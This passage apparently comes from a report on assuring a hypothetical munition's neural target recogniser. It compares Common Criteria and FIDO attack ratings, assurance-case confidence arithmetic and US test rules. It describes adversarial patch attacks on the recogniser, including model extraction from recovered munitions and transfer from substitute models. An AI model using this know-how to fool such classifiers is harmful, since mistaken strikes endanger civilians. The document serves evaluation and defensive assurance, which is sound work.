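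The choice of level matters particularly for learned components, because researchers publish many attacks on neural networks in conference papers and university theses. At VAN.1 and VAN.2, CCMB does not expect evaluators to know specific papers or theses. Evaluators have to search that literature only from VAN.3 upwards.

The points are conventions. CCMB concedes that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Its worked example also seems to be off by a point. In it, an attacker guesses a four-digit code at a terminal that allows 60 attempts an hour, and with 5,026 possible codes the average attack takes about 42 hours. The table gives one point for taking more than a day and another for easy access, which adds up to 2, but the example gives a total of 1. The difference does not affect the example's conclusion, but it could change the rating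 of a product near the edge of a band.

A score is also not a probability. CCMB leaves motivation out of the table because evaluators can't derive the likelihood of an attack from motivation, except in extreme cases. This omission matters less in war, where the buyer can assume that the enemy is motivated.

### A patch attack, factor by factor

On the 620 images with certificates, no patch within the bound works, however high the attacker's effort is rated. Ratings matter for the other 380, and the testers found working patches for 140 of those. The table rates three ways an enemy could get a printed sheet that makes a lorry look like an armoured target from one of the uncertified views. The scores are illustrative, like everything else about the munition.

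| Factor | Extract the model from unexploded munitions | Design the pattern on a substitute model | Print a pattern that already works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six weeks: 7 | One month: 4 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Chip hardware and machine learning: 8 | Machine learning: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Four munitions, three weeks on the bench: 4 | No access needed: 0 | No access needed: 0 |
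| Equipment | Chip-reading bench: 4 | Ordinary computers and a printer: 0 | A printer: 0 |
| Total | 23, High | 10, Enhanced-Basic | 0, Basic |

In the first column, the enemy needs no inside information because the parameters are in the munition. The proof-based claim assumed that the attacker already had those parameters, whereas the rating includes the effort of extracting them. "Multiple experts" applies because reading a chip and attacking a neural network are different fields. If this were the lowest-rated attack that worked, the recogniser could still pass at VAN.4, but not at VAN.5.

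The second attack works only if the pattern transfers from the substitute to the munition's recogniser. If it does, the recogniser fails at VAN.3 and above, however well the supplier has protected the chip. Evaluators who tried only the first attack would then overrate the product by two levels.

Small differences in judgement can also change the result. If another evaluator thinks that the extraction takes a month and that one expert could do both jobs, the first attack drops from 23 points to 18, and the recogniser fails at VAN.4. The supplier will argue for the higher figure, because a successful attack counts less against the certificate if it required more effort.

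The third column is the most awkward for a weapon, because the rating describes the effort behind the first successful attack and indicates little about the effort needed for later ones. CCMB assumes that finding a vulnerability produces a step-by-step script for attacking another copy of the product. Following the script for a smartcard may still take a laboratory bench and some hours with each card, whereas the script for a printed pattern is an image file. An army that has put 23 points' worth of effort into the first attack can equip a thousand lorries for the price of the sheeting, and if the file leaks, anyone with a large printer can do the same.

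An official could ask for two ratings of attacker effort, one for finding an attack and one for repeating it. The BEAT scheme for biometric devices scores these separately, as identification and exploitation. The munition might score 23 for identification and 0 for exploitation, and the official could use the second score to judge how quickly the attack could spread.

### Biometric certification

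Biometric certification is a closer precedent for the two-part case than Common Criteria alone, because laboratories test the same recognition component on ordinary users and against deliberate fakes. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, certifies fingerprint, face, iris and voice recognition. Accredited independent laboratories do the tests, as Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches biometric certification program to grow industry trust* reported when the programme launched. The current rules are in the Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

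International standards separate the two kinds of evidence in much the same way. The ISO/IEC 19989 series applies Common Criteria to biometrics. According to ISO (2020), Part 2 covers recognition performance but not methods of detecting fakes, which are covered in Part 3. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test fake detection and report the results. Biometrics iTC's *SD BIO v1.1*, a supporting document for Common Criteria evaluations, has terms for both sets of measurements.

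FIDO's laboratories measure three rates:

- The false accept rate is the share of attempts in which the device accepts the wrong person, who has made no effort to deceive it.
- The false reject rate is the share of attempts in which it turns away the right person.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate, a term from ISO/IEC 30107-3, is the share of attempts with one type of fake that the device accepts. The standard calls such a type a "species", meaning fakes made by the same method, such as gelatin fingers from one recipe.

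A device can qualify at four levels.

| Requirement | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the error tests | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept rate | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| False reject rate | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| People whose features the laboratory copies | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Accept rate for each species of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

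The document is inconsistent about false accepts. Its table gives the figures above, but a later paragraph sets 1% for BioLevel 1+ and 0.01% for BioLevel 2. The table's figures are more plausible because they fit the sample sizes, and 25 people are far too few to support a claim of 0.01%. At BioLevels 1 and 2, the vendor must support the 0.01% figure with its own test data, and the laboratory only checks that its smaller test is consistent with it.

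### Error rates on sampled users

The error tests correspond to the munition's reliability claim and use the same arithmetic, but at 80% confidence instead of 95%. After a test without failures, the upper limit is 1.61 divided by the number of trials, rather than about 3 divided by that number. The laboratory compares every person's sample with everybody else's, and 245 people make 29,890 pairs. If the device falsely matches none of them, the upper limit on the false accept rate is about 0.005%, below the required 0.01%. At 95% confidence, it would be almost exactly 0.01%.

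Those pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 244 of them. Someone with an unusually ordinary fingerprint could cause many false accepts. When errors occur, the laboratory uses bootstrapping, which means drawing people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, and recalculating the rate. After at least 1,000 rounds, it takes the value that 80% of the results fall below and compares it with the limit. In FIDO's simulation, a device could make 23 errors in 298,900 comparisons before reaching the 0.01% limit. The simulation scattered the errors at random, so a device whose errors cluster around a few people would probably be allowed fewer. The rule for tests without errors does not correct for the dependence between pairs.

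FIDO also prescribes something like an operational profile. Each of three adult age groups must make up 25% to 40% of the test group, and similar ranges apply to gender and skin tone. Each person makes ten attempts under varied conditions, such as different lighting and poses for face recognition. A laboratory can recruit such a group in any large city and compare it with the people who buy the phone, whereas a munition's testers cannot compare their test conditions with those of a future war.

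The FIDO Alliance warns in its certification rules that the false accept rate gives no information about how a device would behave under a dedicated attack. The main limitation of the munition's 3,000 trials is likewise that they don't show how it would behave under such an attack.

### Success rates of deliberate fakes

FIDO reduces the Common Criteria factors to three levels of effort. It assumes that the attacker knows only public information about the product and can easily get one, since anybody can buy it. It then sorts attacks by the remaining factors.

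| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Examples for face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Printed photograph, photograph on a phone |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video of the victim |
| C | More than a week | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face |

The difficulty of copying the victim's features also counts. A photograph from social media is easier to get than a good video, for example.

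The laboratory picks six species from level A and eight from level B. It makes one fake of each species for each of 15 people, or 210 in all, and tries each fake ten times. That gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 altogether. The 7% limit allows at most 10 successful attempts per species, and the 15% limit allows at most 22.

Each species has to pass separately. A fingerprint reader that accepted gelatin fingers from one recipe in 11 of 150 attempts, and no other fake in the remaining 1,950 attempts, would fail BioLevel 2 even though its overall accept rate was only 0.5%. It should fail, because an attacker who knew about the gelatin would use only that recipe. The rule takes the worst case over species and an average within each one. FIDO's separate programme for matching selfies to identity documents adds an overall limit of 4%, but keeps the limit on each species.

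Unlike the other two rates, the attack success rate has no margin for statistical error. Even if all 150 attempts were independent, 10 successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 11% at 95% confidence. The limits also look like practical compromises. An early draft capped the rate at 20% for most species and 50% for the rest. FIDO moved to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% tier a year later.

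Level C attacks are outside the required tests, but the boundary between levels changes over time. In 2023, FIDO added deepfake videos to levels A and B. A deepfake made with a cheap tool that animates a single photograph is now a level A attack, while one made with more sophisticated tools remains in level C. Within a few years, software can let a layman carry out an attack that once required an expert. Anyone who rates attacks on a weapon has to expect the same, especially since a munition may sit in a depot for ten years. The Swedish certifiers allow for a smaller version of this problem by requiring a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before the final version of the report.

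### What a weapons programme could borrow

The most useful rule to borrow is probably FIDO's requirement that a face recogniser be run in all three tests with the same threshold for how close a match must be. Otherwise the vendor could pass the attack tests with a strict threshold and the false-reject test with a lenient one. The munition's buyer should likewise insist that the trials and the attacks use the same parameters and the same threshold for calling something a target.

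The rule requiring a pass for each species would also transfer well, and so would FIDO's check that every fake works. For instance, a laboratory may confirm that a gelatin finger fools a reader with no fake detection before using it in the test. Without such a check, a badly printed patch that cannot fool any recogniser would count as evidence that the one under test is robust. FIDO also requires four of the eight level B species to be tailored to the technology under test, and a weapons red team would want to tailor nearly all of its attacks.

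An attack test the size of FIDO's would give a fairly weak result for the munition. Suppose testers make 15 sheets by one method, fly ten approaches over each, and no attack succeeds. The upper limit on that method's success rate is then 2% at 95% confidence, twenty times the limit for natural conditions. If each sheet either always works or never does, the testers have only 15 independent trials, and the limit rises to 18%. Covering 14 methods would take 2,100 approaches, so most would have to be simulated.

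The laboratory gives the vendor its recipes and materials well before the test. This is fair to vendors and keeps laboratories consistent, but it would be a mistake for a weapons buyer to copy it, because a supplier who knows the recipes can train the recogniser to resist those and little else. The buyer should withhold some of them for the same reason that it withholds its test pictures.

### Where the comparison fails

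These pass limits are not suitable for the munition. At 7% per attempt, an attacker with five independent tries has about a 30% chance of getting in, rising to 56% at 15% per attempt. Phone makers can accept that risk because a thief must first have the phone and a copy of the owner's finger, and the phone can ask for a PIN after a few failures. The munition has no such fallback, and a single successful attack can kill a lorry driver. Its limit would have to be far stricter, and neither FIDO nor Common Criteria offers a basis for choosing it.

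Fakes also take more work to repeat in biometrics than against a munition's recogniser. The laboratory has to make a new fake finger for each of the 15 people, and a thief has to make one for each victim. A pattern that fools the recogniser may fool every munition with the same parameters, so the damage from one successful attack can grow with the size of the stockpile.

Smartcard ratings are credible largely because laboratories have years of practice at attacking the cards and work from shared catalogues of attacks. Other products have similar guides. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers samples, equipment and particular kinds of attack. The 2022 Common Criteria manual gives no values for attacks on learned models, so two laboratories could score the same adversarial patch quite differently.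 Secrecy would also make it harder for weapons testers to share what they learn.

State attackers can exceed the top of the scale. A team of experts from different fields that works for more than six months scores 27 on time and expertise alone, which is beyond High. An enemy's weapons laboratory could easily spend that long on a munition that its forces face every week. A recogniser could therefore pass at VAN.5, the most demanding level, with a known weakness that the laboratory can exploit. Adding higher bands would not help much, because evaluators would need comparable time and skill to test against them.

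The number of chances an attacker gets also complicates the rating. CCMB's rules treat an attack as impossible if the attacker can't get enough samples, for example because a failed attempt will probably destroy the only one. A lorry crew with a munition overhead gets one attempt, so a supplier might argue that there is no window of opportunity. But the enemy can do most of the work beforehand, on recovered munitions or a substitute model, and needs the live munition only for the final few seconds. An enemy who expects only one chance also has a reason to hide the pattern until then, which would prevent analysts from photographing it beforehand.

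A crew with only one attempt cares much more about how often the pattern works than about what it took to design. The basic scoring leaves out reliance on luck, although evaluators may adjust a rating to reflect it. A pattern that works one time in ten may therefore get the same score as one that always works. The less reliable pattern is unlikely to work for a single crew, but if 40 munitions a week each meet a lorry carrying that pattern, about four of those lorries will be labelled as armoured targets.

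## How the two claims are joined and how much confidence they give

The munition's testers have 3,000 clean trials and 620 certificates, and an official has to decide what these establish together. That depends on how the argument joins them. When two legs of an assurance case support the same claim, evidence in one can make up for doubts about the other. The munition's legs cover different conditions, so even perfect evidence in one leaves the other's conditions as uncertain as before. Most research on two-legged arguments concerns legs that support the same claim, so its more encouraging results don't apply here.

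### Corroborating and dividing legs

Legs that support the same claim corroborate each other. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging instructions that should never run in service. Tests give the engineer 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods have unrelated weaknesses, the engineer can multiply the 5% and 10% doubts to get 0.5%, which makes the combined confidence 99.5%.

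Dividing legs each cover a share of the conditions. In another of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else. The engineer is 90%, 95% and 80% confident about these parts, respectively. The overall confidence is the risk-weighted average, 90.5%, which is lower than the 95% for the best-supported part.

Corroborating legs support the same claim, so if one fails, the other can still support it. Here the legs are dividing, meaning they support separate claims, so the argument needs both. The munition's 3,000 trials contained no patches, so they can't make up for a missing certificate, and a certificate against patches is hardly any evidence about errors in heavy rain.

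Joining the two claims in the wrong structure can greatly change how much confidence the argument appears to give. Suppose an official is 95% confident in the reliability claim but only 40% confident in the bounded-adversary claim.

| How the official joins the claims | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| As corroborating legs, by multiplying the doubts | 97% |
| As dividing legs with half the risk in each, by averaging | 67.5% |
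| As two claims that must both be true | 35% to 40% |

The 97% figure is unreasonable here because it implies that good-weather trials have nearly removed a serious doubt about patches. The average is more sensible, but it assumes that the split of risk between the legs stays fixed, and an enemy who learns about the patches can shift the risk into the weaker leg. For a weapon that will face such an enemy, the official should require both claims to be true. The confidence is then 35% if the two doubts never overlap and 40% if they overlap as much as possible.

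Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended the more cautious calculation, which adds up the doubts, for assurance cases in general. They no longer do, because in a large argument the doubts accumulate until the top claim has almost no support, whatever form the argument takes. This objection is weaker for an argument with only two legs.

All of these percentages are personal judgements, and critics say they suggest a precision nobody has. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. They also cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. They want assessors to check an argument's logic before calculating anything, and to use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. That seems about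 right for the munition. An official can't justify choosing 40% over 45%, but the gap between 97% and 40% comes from the structure of the argument and would remain under any reasonable change in the inputs.

### The claim that the division is complete

Legs that divide a claim between them need a third claim, that the division leaves nothing out. Bloomfield and Rushby make this a side condition of the argument, that the parts are "disjoint and complete", and require separate evidence for it. They multiply the overall confidence by the confidence in the side condition. In their hazard example, the engineer is 99% sure of the side condition, so the overall confidence drops only from 90.5% to 89.6%. If the munition's official is 80% sure that the two claims cover everything, the overall confidence drops from 35% to 40% down to 28% to 32%.

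If the parts overlap, meaning they aren't disjoint, the result is only too cautious. Leaving something out is worse because the omission can't be detected from the figures.

In the hazard example, it is easy to leave out a part of the argument. The two hazards can occur together, and evidence about each alone may not cover the combination, so one part for each hazard may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a second instance of a hazard could arrive while the system is still dealing with the first.

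For the munition, one such combination is a patch in fog. The random trials include fog but no patches, and the certificates cover patches only on the 1,000 images that the testers chose. If fog makes up 1% of encounters, about ten of those images show it. The certified accuracy would be only one percentage point higher if all ten had certificates than if none did, so the 62% figure is almost no evidence about patches in fog. Testers who care about the combination have to sample it separately.

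Adding a part called "everything else" makes any division complete. For the munition, that part would contain a second sheet on the same roof, a lamp pointed at the camera, tampered training data and the vans with welded plates. This closes the logical gap but provides no evidence about any of these cases. In the hazard example, an engineer with no confidence about the remaining 10% of the risk would have an overall confidence of 82.5% instead of 90.5%. The drop would probably be larger for the munition, because an enemy can look for attacks specifically in the "everything else" part.

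A better test of completeness is to give the case to people who did not write it and ask them to name a condition that neither of the first two claims covers. One valid example refutes the third claim. If they find none, the case may still be incomplete, because their search is limited by what they know about vehicles, cameras and the enemy. Incidents after fielding provide further evidence. If an investigator can't assign a mistaken strike to either of the first two claims, the case has an omission, regardless of how the strike affected the error rate.

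### Two-legged arguments in nuclear and military software

Engineers developed two-legged arguments because they doubted that any single type of evidence could establish the safety of software. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several versions. For the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, one leg relied on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system. A British military standard, Def Stan 00-55, paired logical proof with statistical testing. A civil aviation standard allowed a complicated main argument backed by a deliberately simple one. Sometimes the legs use the same evidence and differ only in who analyses it.

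Def Stan 00-55 also joins a proof to random trials, but it is not a close precedent for the munition because its proof and trials support the same claim. If a program is proved to have no faults, it also meets any limit on its failure rate. The munition's proof covers only patches on 620 images, and it does not show how the munition will perform on the next lorry it meets in the rain.

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate what corroboration can add. Suppose a statistical test gives 90% confidence if its assumptions hold, and the assessor is 90% sure that they do. If the assessor pessimistically treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, the test alone gives 81% confidence. A proof gives certainty if the specification is right, and the assessor is 90% sure of that too. With both legs, the claim can be false only if two things go wrong:

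1. The specification is wrong, which has a probability of 10%.
2. The test also fails to support the claim, either because its assumptions are false (10%) or because its result is misleading even though they are true (9%).

If these doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 10% of 19%, or 1.9%, and the confidence rises to 98.1%.

The gain shrinks if the assumptions tend to fail together. For two statistical tests with the same figures as before, Bloomfield and Littlewood find that confidence rises from 81% to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are false. It rises only to 85.5% if that chance is 5%, and does not rise at all if it is 10%, which means the two sets always fail together.

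They doubt that real arguments are ever independent of each other. An assessor who discovers that the test conditions were unrealistic has learned that the engineers misunderstood how people use the system, and should therefore trust their specification less too. They also point to physics, where researchers checked one another's measurements but were still overconfident about the values of physical constants for more than a century.

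Evidence can still be corroborated within each half of the munition's case. For example, the red team can attack the 620 certified images to check the software that issued the certificates. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the software is faulty, and that attacks would expose a faulty version four times out of five. If every attack fails, the chance of a fault falls to about 2%. Live and simulated trials could support the reliability claim in the same way. But corroborating one half of the case doesn't raise confidence in the other.

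### When additional good evidence lowers confidence

Even corroborating evidence can affect confidence in unexpected ways. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an assessor who has both a proof and a set of tests that found no failures. The model links six variables: the program's failure probability, whether the specification is correct, whether the oracle used to determine test results is correct, the outcome of the proof, the outcome of the tests, and the decision to accept the claim. Twelve parameters describe the assessor's beliefs.

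Some of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. One is that any program will pass the proof if the specification is wrong, and another is that the oracle will report no failures if it is wrong. But Littlewood and Wright assume that the tests match real use perfectly, which they admit is unrealistic.

The second leg usually reduces doubt. In one example, the proof and the tests each leave, on their own, a 12% doubt that the failure probability is below 0.1%, and together they leave 4.5%. An assessor who assumed the two legs were independent would have multiplied the doubts to get 1.4%, understating the doubt by a factor of three.

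Whether the specification and the test oracle are wrong together can matter more than the amount of testing. In a version where a proof against a correct specification never errs, the assessor starts with a 20% doubt about the specification, then sees 4,602 clean tests and a successful proof. If the oracle is sound whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is about 0.02%. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, it is 9.8%, more than 400 times as large.

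In their most surprising example, good news does harm:

| Evidence | Confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful proof | 96.59% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

An assessor who already has the clean test results becomes less confident on learning that the proof succeeded. The assessor was almost sure beforehand that the program had some fault, so the proof had less than a 1% chance of succeeding if the specification was correct. It was certain to succeed if the specification was wrong, so its success raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to nearly 4%. In this example, a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, in which case the 10,006 clean results may only show that the oracle missed failures.

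The earlier case in which more than 17,000 clean tests lowered confidence comes from the same model. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that produce such results, and concede that some of their values look implausible. They also found no example in which adding clean tests to a successful proof reduced confidence, so the effect may run in only one direction.

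Something similar could happen with the munition, even though its two legs cover different conditions. Suppose the testers report a certified accuracy of 95% against patches covering 2% of the image, while published results for patches of about that size are nearer 60%. A sensible official would first suspect that the images were too easy. If the 3,000 trials drew on the same collection, the official would also trust the reliability claim less, because both legs depend on the images being hard enough.

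### How doubt about a claim changes the failure rate

A supplier might say, "We are 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000." An official who wants to use this claim in a larger calculation needs to combine the confidence and the bound into one number. Bishop and colleagues derive one that is certain to be pessimistic enough.

Call the claimed limit y and the doubt about it x. The worst case consistent with these beliefs has two parts:

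1. With probability 1 − x, the claim is true, but only just, and the component fails with probability y.
2. With probability x, the claim is false, and the component fails every time.

The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

To support a final figure of 0.001 from a claim that the failure probability is below 0.0001, the doubt about that claim can be at most 0.0009, or about 99.91% confidence. The doubt x must always be smaller than the final figure, however small y is. For the munition, if an official treats the 95% confidence in the 0.1% limit as a degree of belief, the formula gives about 5.1%, about fifty times the supplier's advertised limit.

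Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful when it depends on prior beliefs alone. Failure-free operation lowers it quickly, because a component that always fails would fail on the first demand. In their example, an expert is 99% confident in a limit of 0.0005, and the bound falls from about 0.0105 to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. No number of failure-free demands can bring it below 0.0005 unless the expert also gives some probability to the component being perfect or states a belief about a stricter limit.

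This remedy helps the reliability leg much more than the adversary leg. It requires demands that represent actual use and an oracle that misses nothing, and random trials can nearly meet both conditions. Failed red-team attacks don't represent the attacks an enemy will choose, so fifty of them don't improve the bound in the same way. The harsh version of the formula therefore applies to the adversary leg.

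### Applying the bound to the patch claim

Of the munition's 1,000 test images, 380 have no certificate. If an enemy's patch stays within the bound and succeeds on every uncertified image, the failure rate under attack is 38%. Now suppose the official has a 10% doubt that the enemy will stay within the bound, and assumes that any larger attack always works. The worst case rises to

0.10 + 0.38 − 0.10 × 0.38 = 0.442

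or about 44%. The table gives the same calculation for other doubts and for recognisers with better certificates.

| Doubt that the enemy stays within the bound | 62% certified | 90% certified | 99% certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38.6% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% | 56.6% | 37.0% | 30.7% |

With 62% certified accuracy, the munition's main problem is the images without certificates. Complete certainty about what the enemy can do would reduce the worst case only from 44% to 38%. For a recogniser with 99% certified accuracy, the main problem is doubt about what the enemy can do. Raising certified accuracy to 99.9% would reduce the worst case only from 10.9% to 10.1%, so a programme at that point should spend its money on resolving that doubt or on certifying larger patches.

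The 44% also needs a correction for sampling. With only 1,000 images, the true share without certificates could be as high as 41% at 95% confidence. If the official adds the remaining 5% doubt to the 10% doubt about the enemy, the formula gives about 50%.

Even this figure is an average over images, so it does not limit an enemy who can choose the view.

The doubt can also mean two different things. It may mean that one attack in ten will use a larger patch, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy has larger sheets and will use them every time. The formula gives 44% for a single attack in both cases, but the difference matters over a campaign, because in the second case either nearly every munition is exposed or none is. Bishop and colleagues warn against raising the bound for one demand to a power to cover many, and this is an example of why. All of these figures apply only once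 an enemy attacks, so they can't be compared directly with the reliability claim's 0.1%.

### The division of testing in US rules

US test rules already separate the two bodies of evidence to some extent. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense assigns effectiveness and suitability to operational testing. For systems that use AI, this includes safety, accuracy, how well operators can predict the system's behavior, and whether they can react in time when it does something unexpected.

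The manual places deliberate attacks on the AI mainly under live-fire testing, which must include four techniques:

- Evasion includes the use of printed patches.
- Poisoning tampers with the data that developers use to train, validate or test a model.
- Interrogation means querying a system to obtain information from it.
- Extraction retrieves particular information or features from data.

This list is wider than the munition's adversary claim, which covers only one form of evasion and excludes access to the training data. Interrogation and extraction matter indirectly, since they could give an enemy the knowledge needed to design a patch.

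The division is not strict. Testers may have to evaluate a model's security, safety and stability "in the presence of adversarial attacks" before it goes into the complete system. Operational and live-fire plans both have to account for conditions that push a system outside its expected limits, including accidental and malicious poisoning. Some overlap is useful because two test teams are less likely to miss a problem if both have to look for it.

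The Department of Defense comes closest to a completeness claim when it requires both groups of testers to define the operational space, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for the system's performance "across the full space". The manual has no formula for the rationale, and no rule for a recogniser that passes its operational tests but fails an evasion test. An official who reads two separate reports may be tempted to let a good one make up for a bad one, which is the mistake behind the 97% figure.

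The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, or to generative AI. The department plans to extend it to these once their test procedures have matured. The munition's recogniser is a supervised classifier, so the manual applies to it. If the munition also used reinforcement learning to steer its dive, the manual would not apply to that function. A complete assurance case would still have to cover it, because steering affects which views the recogniser gets and for how long.

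### A single case under one top claim

Kapusta and colleagues propose a single assurance case that treats an enemy's deception as an external cause of risk, which developers identify and assess along with the others. This keeps deception from being missed between separate reviews, but it doesn't determine how to combine the statistical and adversarial legs of the argument. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of risk-assessment method to the developer, so a programme could follow their framework and still multiply doubts that should be kept separate.

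An official has to weigh both the known remaining risks and the risks that come from understanding those risks poorly, a distinction the formulas omit. For the munition, the 380 images without certificates are a known weakness, while the doubt about larger patches concerns how well the testers understand the enemy. Reporting the 38% and the 10% separately would preserve that distinction, because an official who sees only the combined 44% can't tell which of the two to work on.

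Kapusta and colleagues also make assurance depend on continued work after fielding. A programme prepares for assurance, establishes it, and must then maintain it with new checks at intervals or after particular events. The third claim needs this maintenance more than the other two. The results of the 3,000 trials still hold for the tested recogniser, and a valid certificate remains valid as long as the parameters stay the same, but a new enemy tactic can suddenly make the division incomplete.

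Their top claim covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope", which is a problem for a weapon. Suppose the munition's supplier defines the scope to include patches covering up to 2% of the image, and an enemy covers a lorry's whole roof with a printed sheet. The munition strikes the lorry, yet the top claim can still be true because the attack was outside the scope. A supplier can make almost any case complete by narrowing its scope. The official should therefore compare the two claims with the conditions in which commanders expect to use the munition, not only with the supplier's scope.

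## Whether the two results can be merged into one risk figure

An official choosing between two munitions, or between paying for more trials and paying for better certificates, would find one failure probability easier to use than two. A mistaken strike does the same harm whatever its cause, and the Department of Defense's definition of failure covers all causes. Procedures that sort hazards by severity and probability also call for a single probability.

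Probability theory offers a way to calculate one. Let a be the share of encounters with civilian vehicles in which an enemy attacks the recogniser, pn the probability of failure in natural conditions, and pa the probability of failure under attack. The law of total probability gives

P = (1 − a) × pn + a × pa

For the munition, pn is at most 0.1%, and pa is 38% if a patch works on every image that has no certificate.

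| Encounters under attack (a) | Merged failure probability (P) | Part of P due to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 28% |
| 1% | 0.48% | 79% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 98% |

The arithmetic is sound, but the testers never measured a, and P varies by a factor of 28 across the values of a in the table. Attacks account for more than half of P once the enemy attacks in more than about one in 380 encounters.

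The best argument for merging is that any decision implies a value of a. An official who will tolerate a 0.5% failure rate and approves the munition has in effect assumed that attacks will be rare. Refusing to calculate P leaves that assumption in place but unstated, which makes it harder to challenge. The argument is good, but a merged figure still depends on four premises: that someone can estimate a, that a does not depend on pa, that pa is a probability, and that munitions fail independently of one another.

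### Estimating how often the enemy attacks

Because pn is a rate per civilian vehicle, a must be the share of civilian vehicles that carry a patch. A report that the enemy has put patches on half its decoys doesn't give that share. Analysts could estimate it by counting patches on civilian lorries. By the formula for random trials, 299 independent encounters without a patch would support a value of a below 1% at 95% confidence. But the enemy could be saving printed patches for an offensive, and past encounters would not reveal this.

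Terrorism analysts have argued over a similar problem. US homeland security agencies often calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. For the munition, threat corresponds to a and vulnerability to pa.

In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed a computer model that the Department of Homeland Security had built to assess the risk from 28 biological agents. Experts had supplied probabilities for what terrorists would choose to do, as they might for the path of a hurricane. The council considered this a fundamental mistake because, for decisions this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It wanted models in which terrorists watch American defences and pursue their own aims, and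 it advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. The council still thought probability theory was suited to the task.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended expert estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They pointed out that governments already act on uncertain intelligence and usually express it in words, which can be worse than numbers. A US intelligence estimate of 1951 called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35, but the State Department had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If a threat report used such a phrase for patch attacks, and readers took it to mean that anywhere from 20% to 80% of encounters would involve one, the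 munition's P could be anywhere from 7.7% to 30%.

Ezell and colleagues also argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows. Analysts can therefore estimate the attack probability for present defences and reassess it when the defences change. Since nobody can be sure that the enemy has noticed a change, Ezell and colleagues suggested showing officials the revised risk beside the original one. This approach answers the complaint that an estimate goes out of date, but it helps less when the enemy knows something the analysts don't.

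### When the attack rate depends on the weakness

The merged formula treats a as fixed, but the enemy chooses it, probably after learning how well patches work. Suppose developers improve the recogniser and pa falls from 38% to 19%. If a stays at 1%, the contribution from attacks falls from 0.38% to 0.19%. If the enemy loses interest and attacks half as often, the contribution falls to 0.095%. But an enemy who wants to provoke a certain number of civilian deaths each month could put out twice as many patches, which would keep the contribution at 0.38%. The merged figure might therefore overstate or understate the value of the improvement.

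Averages also mislead when the enemy attacks mainly where the recogniser is weak. Suppose patches succeed 76% of the time in half of all encounters and never in the other half, so pa averages 38%. If the enemy attacks 10% of encounters at random, attacks add 3.8 percentage points to P. If it makes the same number of attacks but only where patches can work, they add 7.6 points.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods based on this product have weaknesses that can keep them from directing money to where it would reduce risk most. Brown and Cox (2011), replying to Ezell and colleagues, listed the neglect of dependencies between the factors among the earlier criticisms. Their own objection, in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, is that attack probabilities depend on what the attacker knows,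 which the defender's experts may not know, however well they judge probabilities.

In their example, an attacker can choose between two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or divide the budget between them, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so the defender should apparently concentrate on B.

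Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker turns to A. Concentrating the budget on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing it saves 576,000. The defender estimated the chances of success correctly but made the wrong choice because those estimates left out the attacker's research.

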